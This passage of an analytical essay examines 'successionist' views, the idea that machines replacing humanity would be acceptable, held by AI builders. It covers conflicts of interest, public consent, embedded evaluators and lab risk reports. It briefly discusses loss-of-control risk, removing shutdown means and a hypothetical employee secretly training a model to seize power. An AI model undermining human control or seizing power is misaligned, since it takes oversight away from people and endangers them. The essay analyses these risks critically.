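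Torres is founding an institute to oppose these ideologies and hopes to influence the progressives elected to Congress that November. The institute's natural allies are hard to identify, because Torres counts even Yudkowsky, who has campaigned as hard as anyone for a ban, among the people who want humanity replaced. De Garis expected everyone who opposed the machines to join a single Terran camp, but so far they are also arguing with one another.

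### Whether welcoming succession is a conflict of interest

The opinion that it would be fine for machines to replace us can affect how someone does his job. "Conflict of interest" is a poor term for this because it usually involves money, as when a doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a reason to prescribe its drugs that has nothing to do with her patients. Someone who holds this opinion about machines gains nothing personally if they replace us.

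Suppose a builder thinks that losing humanity would be 99 times as bad as succeeding with AI would be good. By his own standards, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of losing is below 1 in 100, since at that point the expected gain and loss are equal. If he comes to believe that the machines would make up for half of the loss, he will accept a chance of up to about 1 in 50. If he believes they would make up for all of it, he will accept any risk. He could do so while wishing nobody harm and reporting his estimates honestly. Two people could agree that a model carries a 1.5% risk of catastrophe and still disagree about releasing it, only because they disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be.

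American courts face a similar problem when choosing juries for death penalty cases. A judge may exclude someone whose opinion of the penalty would substantially impair their ability to follow the law, but not someone who merely dislikes it. The same rule would suit a lab. A successionist who can apply its safety standards as written could do nearly any job there, but one who would quietly relax them should not be approving releases.

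This would work only if the standards said clearly what to do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of losing control over AI as nascent, with no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. METR's researchers had the same difficulty inside Anthropic. They write in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends more on the judgement of whoever makes it, and so on how much that person would mind being wrong.

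Ordinary financial conflicts are more common and probably more important. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares in his company. Amodei had proposed that independent evaluators work inside each lab, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and predicts that an evaluator working alongside its staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for one. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Enron's relationship with its accountants, Arthur Andersen.

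Amodei moved some way towards this criticism in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. The law would restrain both greedy and successionist builders without anyone having to determine their motives.

### Whose consent

Clark said that the rest of the world would surely want a vote on AI and deserved one. Teslo found no consent from most of humanity in the plans for a handover. Sam Altman seems to have understood the complaint. Torres quotes him as saying that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him.

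Requiring everybody's consent would also have ruled out cars, power stations and the internet. Nobody asked the whole world about them, and all have killed people who never agreed to them. Torres writes that approximately all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want AI to take over. This is rhetoric, since nobody has polled them, though the majority is probably very large. But even a large majority usually can't veto what a few people want to invent.

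Succession differs from cars because people could not reverse it. A country that regrets its cars can ban them from its cities, and some have begun to, but people who regretted handing the world to a superintelligence would need its consent to get it back. It is reasonable to demand more agreement for a decision that the people who made it and their children can never revisit. A clear decision by elected governments might be enough for a handover that leaves everyone alive and comfortable, but not for extinction. If 90% of people voted to die and leave the Earth to machines, they would have no right to take the other 10% with them.

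The argument from consent applies to everyone who imposes the risk, whatever they hope for. A builder who dreads succession but thinks his work has a 5% chance of causing it needs permission as much as one who welcomes it at the same odds. The frightened builder can say that somebody worse would otherwise go first, but that is an excuse for acting without permission.

It is also unclear what the public would be voting on. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build it first and the benefits are great. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He therefore offers society a say in how fast to build AI and under what rules, but leaves the builders to decide whether to build it at all. He may be right that no country could stop alone, but voters who can choose only how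 fast to build AI have not consented to the result.

### "An opinion is not a plan"

Those who welcome succession can reply that they have only expressed an opinion. Philosophers often defend alarming conclusions, and societies benefit from letting them. Sutton works on his own design, has no power over the leading models, and said that any change should be voluntary. Treating him as a conspirator would be absurd and would discourage others from speaking. Even de Garis, who admitted that he was privately a Cosmist, used his opinion mainly to frighten people.

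The reply becomes weaker as the speaker gains power. A poet who says "It would be fine if this bridge fell down" is harmlessly eccentric, but the same remark is a serious matter when it comes from the engineer who inspects the bridge. She may inspect it perfectly well, and nobody should punish her for a thought. Still, the people who drive across the bridge may fairly ask her to explain herself, and ask for a second inspector.

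Musk says he decided to start OpenAI because Page was indifferent to human survival. OpenAI went on to build some of the most powerful models in the world. If Musk's account is right, Page's opinion helped start an AI race without Page intending to.

### Looking for a decision

The clearest evidence that a welcome for succession had changed a decision at a lab would be a record from the time, such as an email or meeting minutes, in which someone gave it as a reason. Without such a record, the belief is very hard to detect, because a successionist would presumably favour building faster and spending less on safeguards, as would someone who wanted to beat a competitor. The most revealing decisions would be those that both cost the company money and weakened human control, such as removing the means of shutting a model down when no customer had asked for it.

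No case is on record of a speaker's views on human obsolescence changing a specific decision about a working system. Page's reported remarks come closest in time to large decisions, since he was running Google while it paid for DeepMind, but Google had ample commercial reasons to do that. Musk's preference for curiosity over obedience shows that a builder's view of who will be in charge can affect what he tries to build. But he described only a principle to Isaacson and did not say which training decisions at xAI followed from it.

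There is also little documented evidence of effects on people's jobs. Michael Druggan left xAI over his posts in favour of succession. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) covers a lawsuit by another former xAI engineer, who now runs a think tank on AI safety and says he was fired for raising safety concerns. His claims are not about succession, and the lawsuit gives only his side.

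There is much better evidence that fear of AI has changed decisions than that hope of being replaced by it has. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their models' training after the incidents of 2026 to make it safer. The companies announced this and gave their reasons, which is unsurprising because caution is good publicity. They would have reason to hide a decision made in the hope that AI would replace people.

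Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" and rates it low. That category would include an employee who secretly trained a model to seize power, whether for a foreign government or for the good of the universe. Outsiders have limited ability to check the assessment. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose that the removals had happened. Embedded evaluators would be more likely than anyone else outside the company to find an email in which somebody approved a model because he looked forward to its taking over, but under those terms Anthropic could still decide whether the public read it.
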